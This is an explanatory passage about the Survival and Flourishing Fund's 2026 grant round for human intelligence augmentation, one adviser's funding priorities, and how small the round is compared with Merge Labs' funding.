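Very little money goes to augmentation as a response to AI. The clearest example of such funding comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker supported largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In a special 2026 round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, it planned to give $2–4 million to organisations that applied by 8 July. Several advisers recommended grants, and the funder made the final decisions.

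Before the deadline, Benson-Tilsen, one of the advisers, published a list of the work he hoped to support. He put genetic methods for future children first, and also wanted better tests for real increases in intelligence and studies of how amplification would affect the risk from AI. He was sceptical of funding brain emulation, mainly because he considers it dangerous, and said software tools would need strong evidence. His enthusiasm for amplification is unsurprising, since he works on it himself, but he invited applicants who disagreed to change his mind.

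Even at $4 million, the round would cover only 2 per cent of his lowest estimate for developing a strong genetic method. Merge Labs' first announced funding was 63 times as large, and much of it came from investors who also want to build artificial minds.
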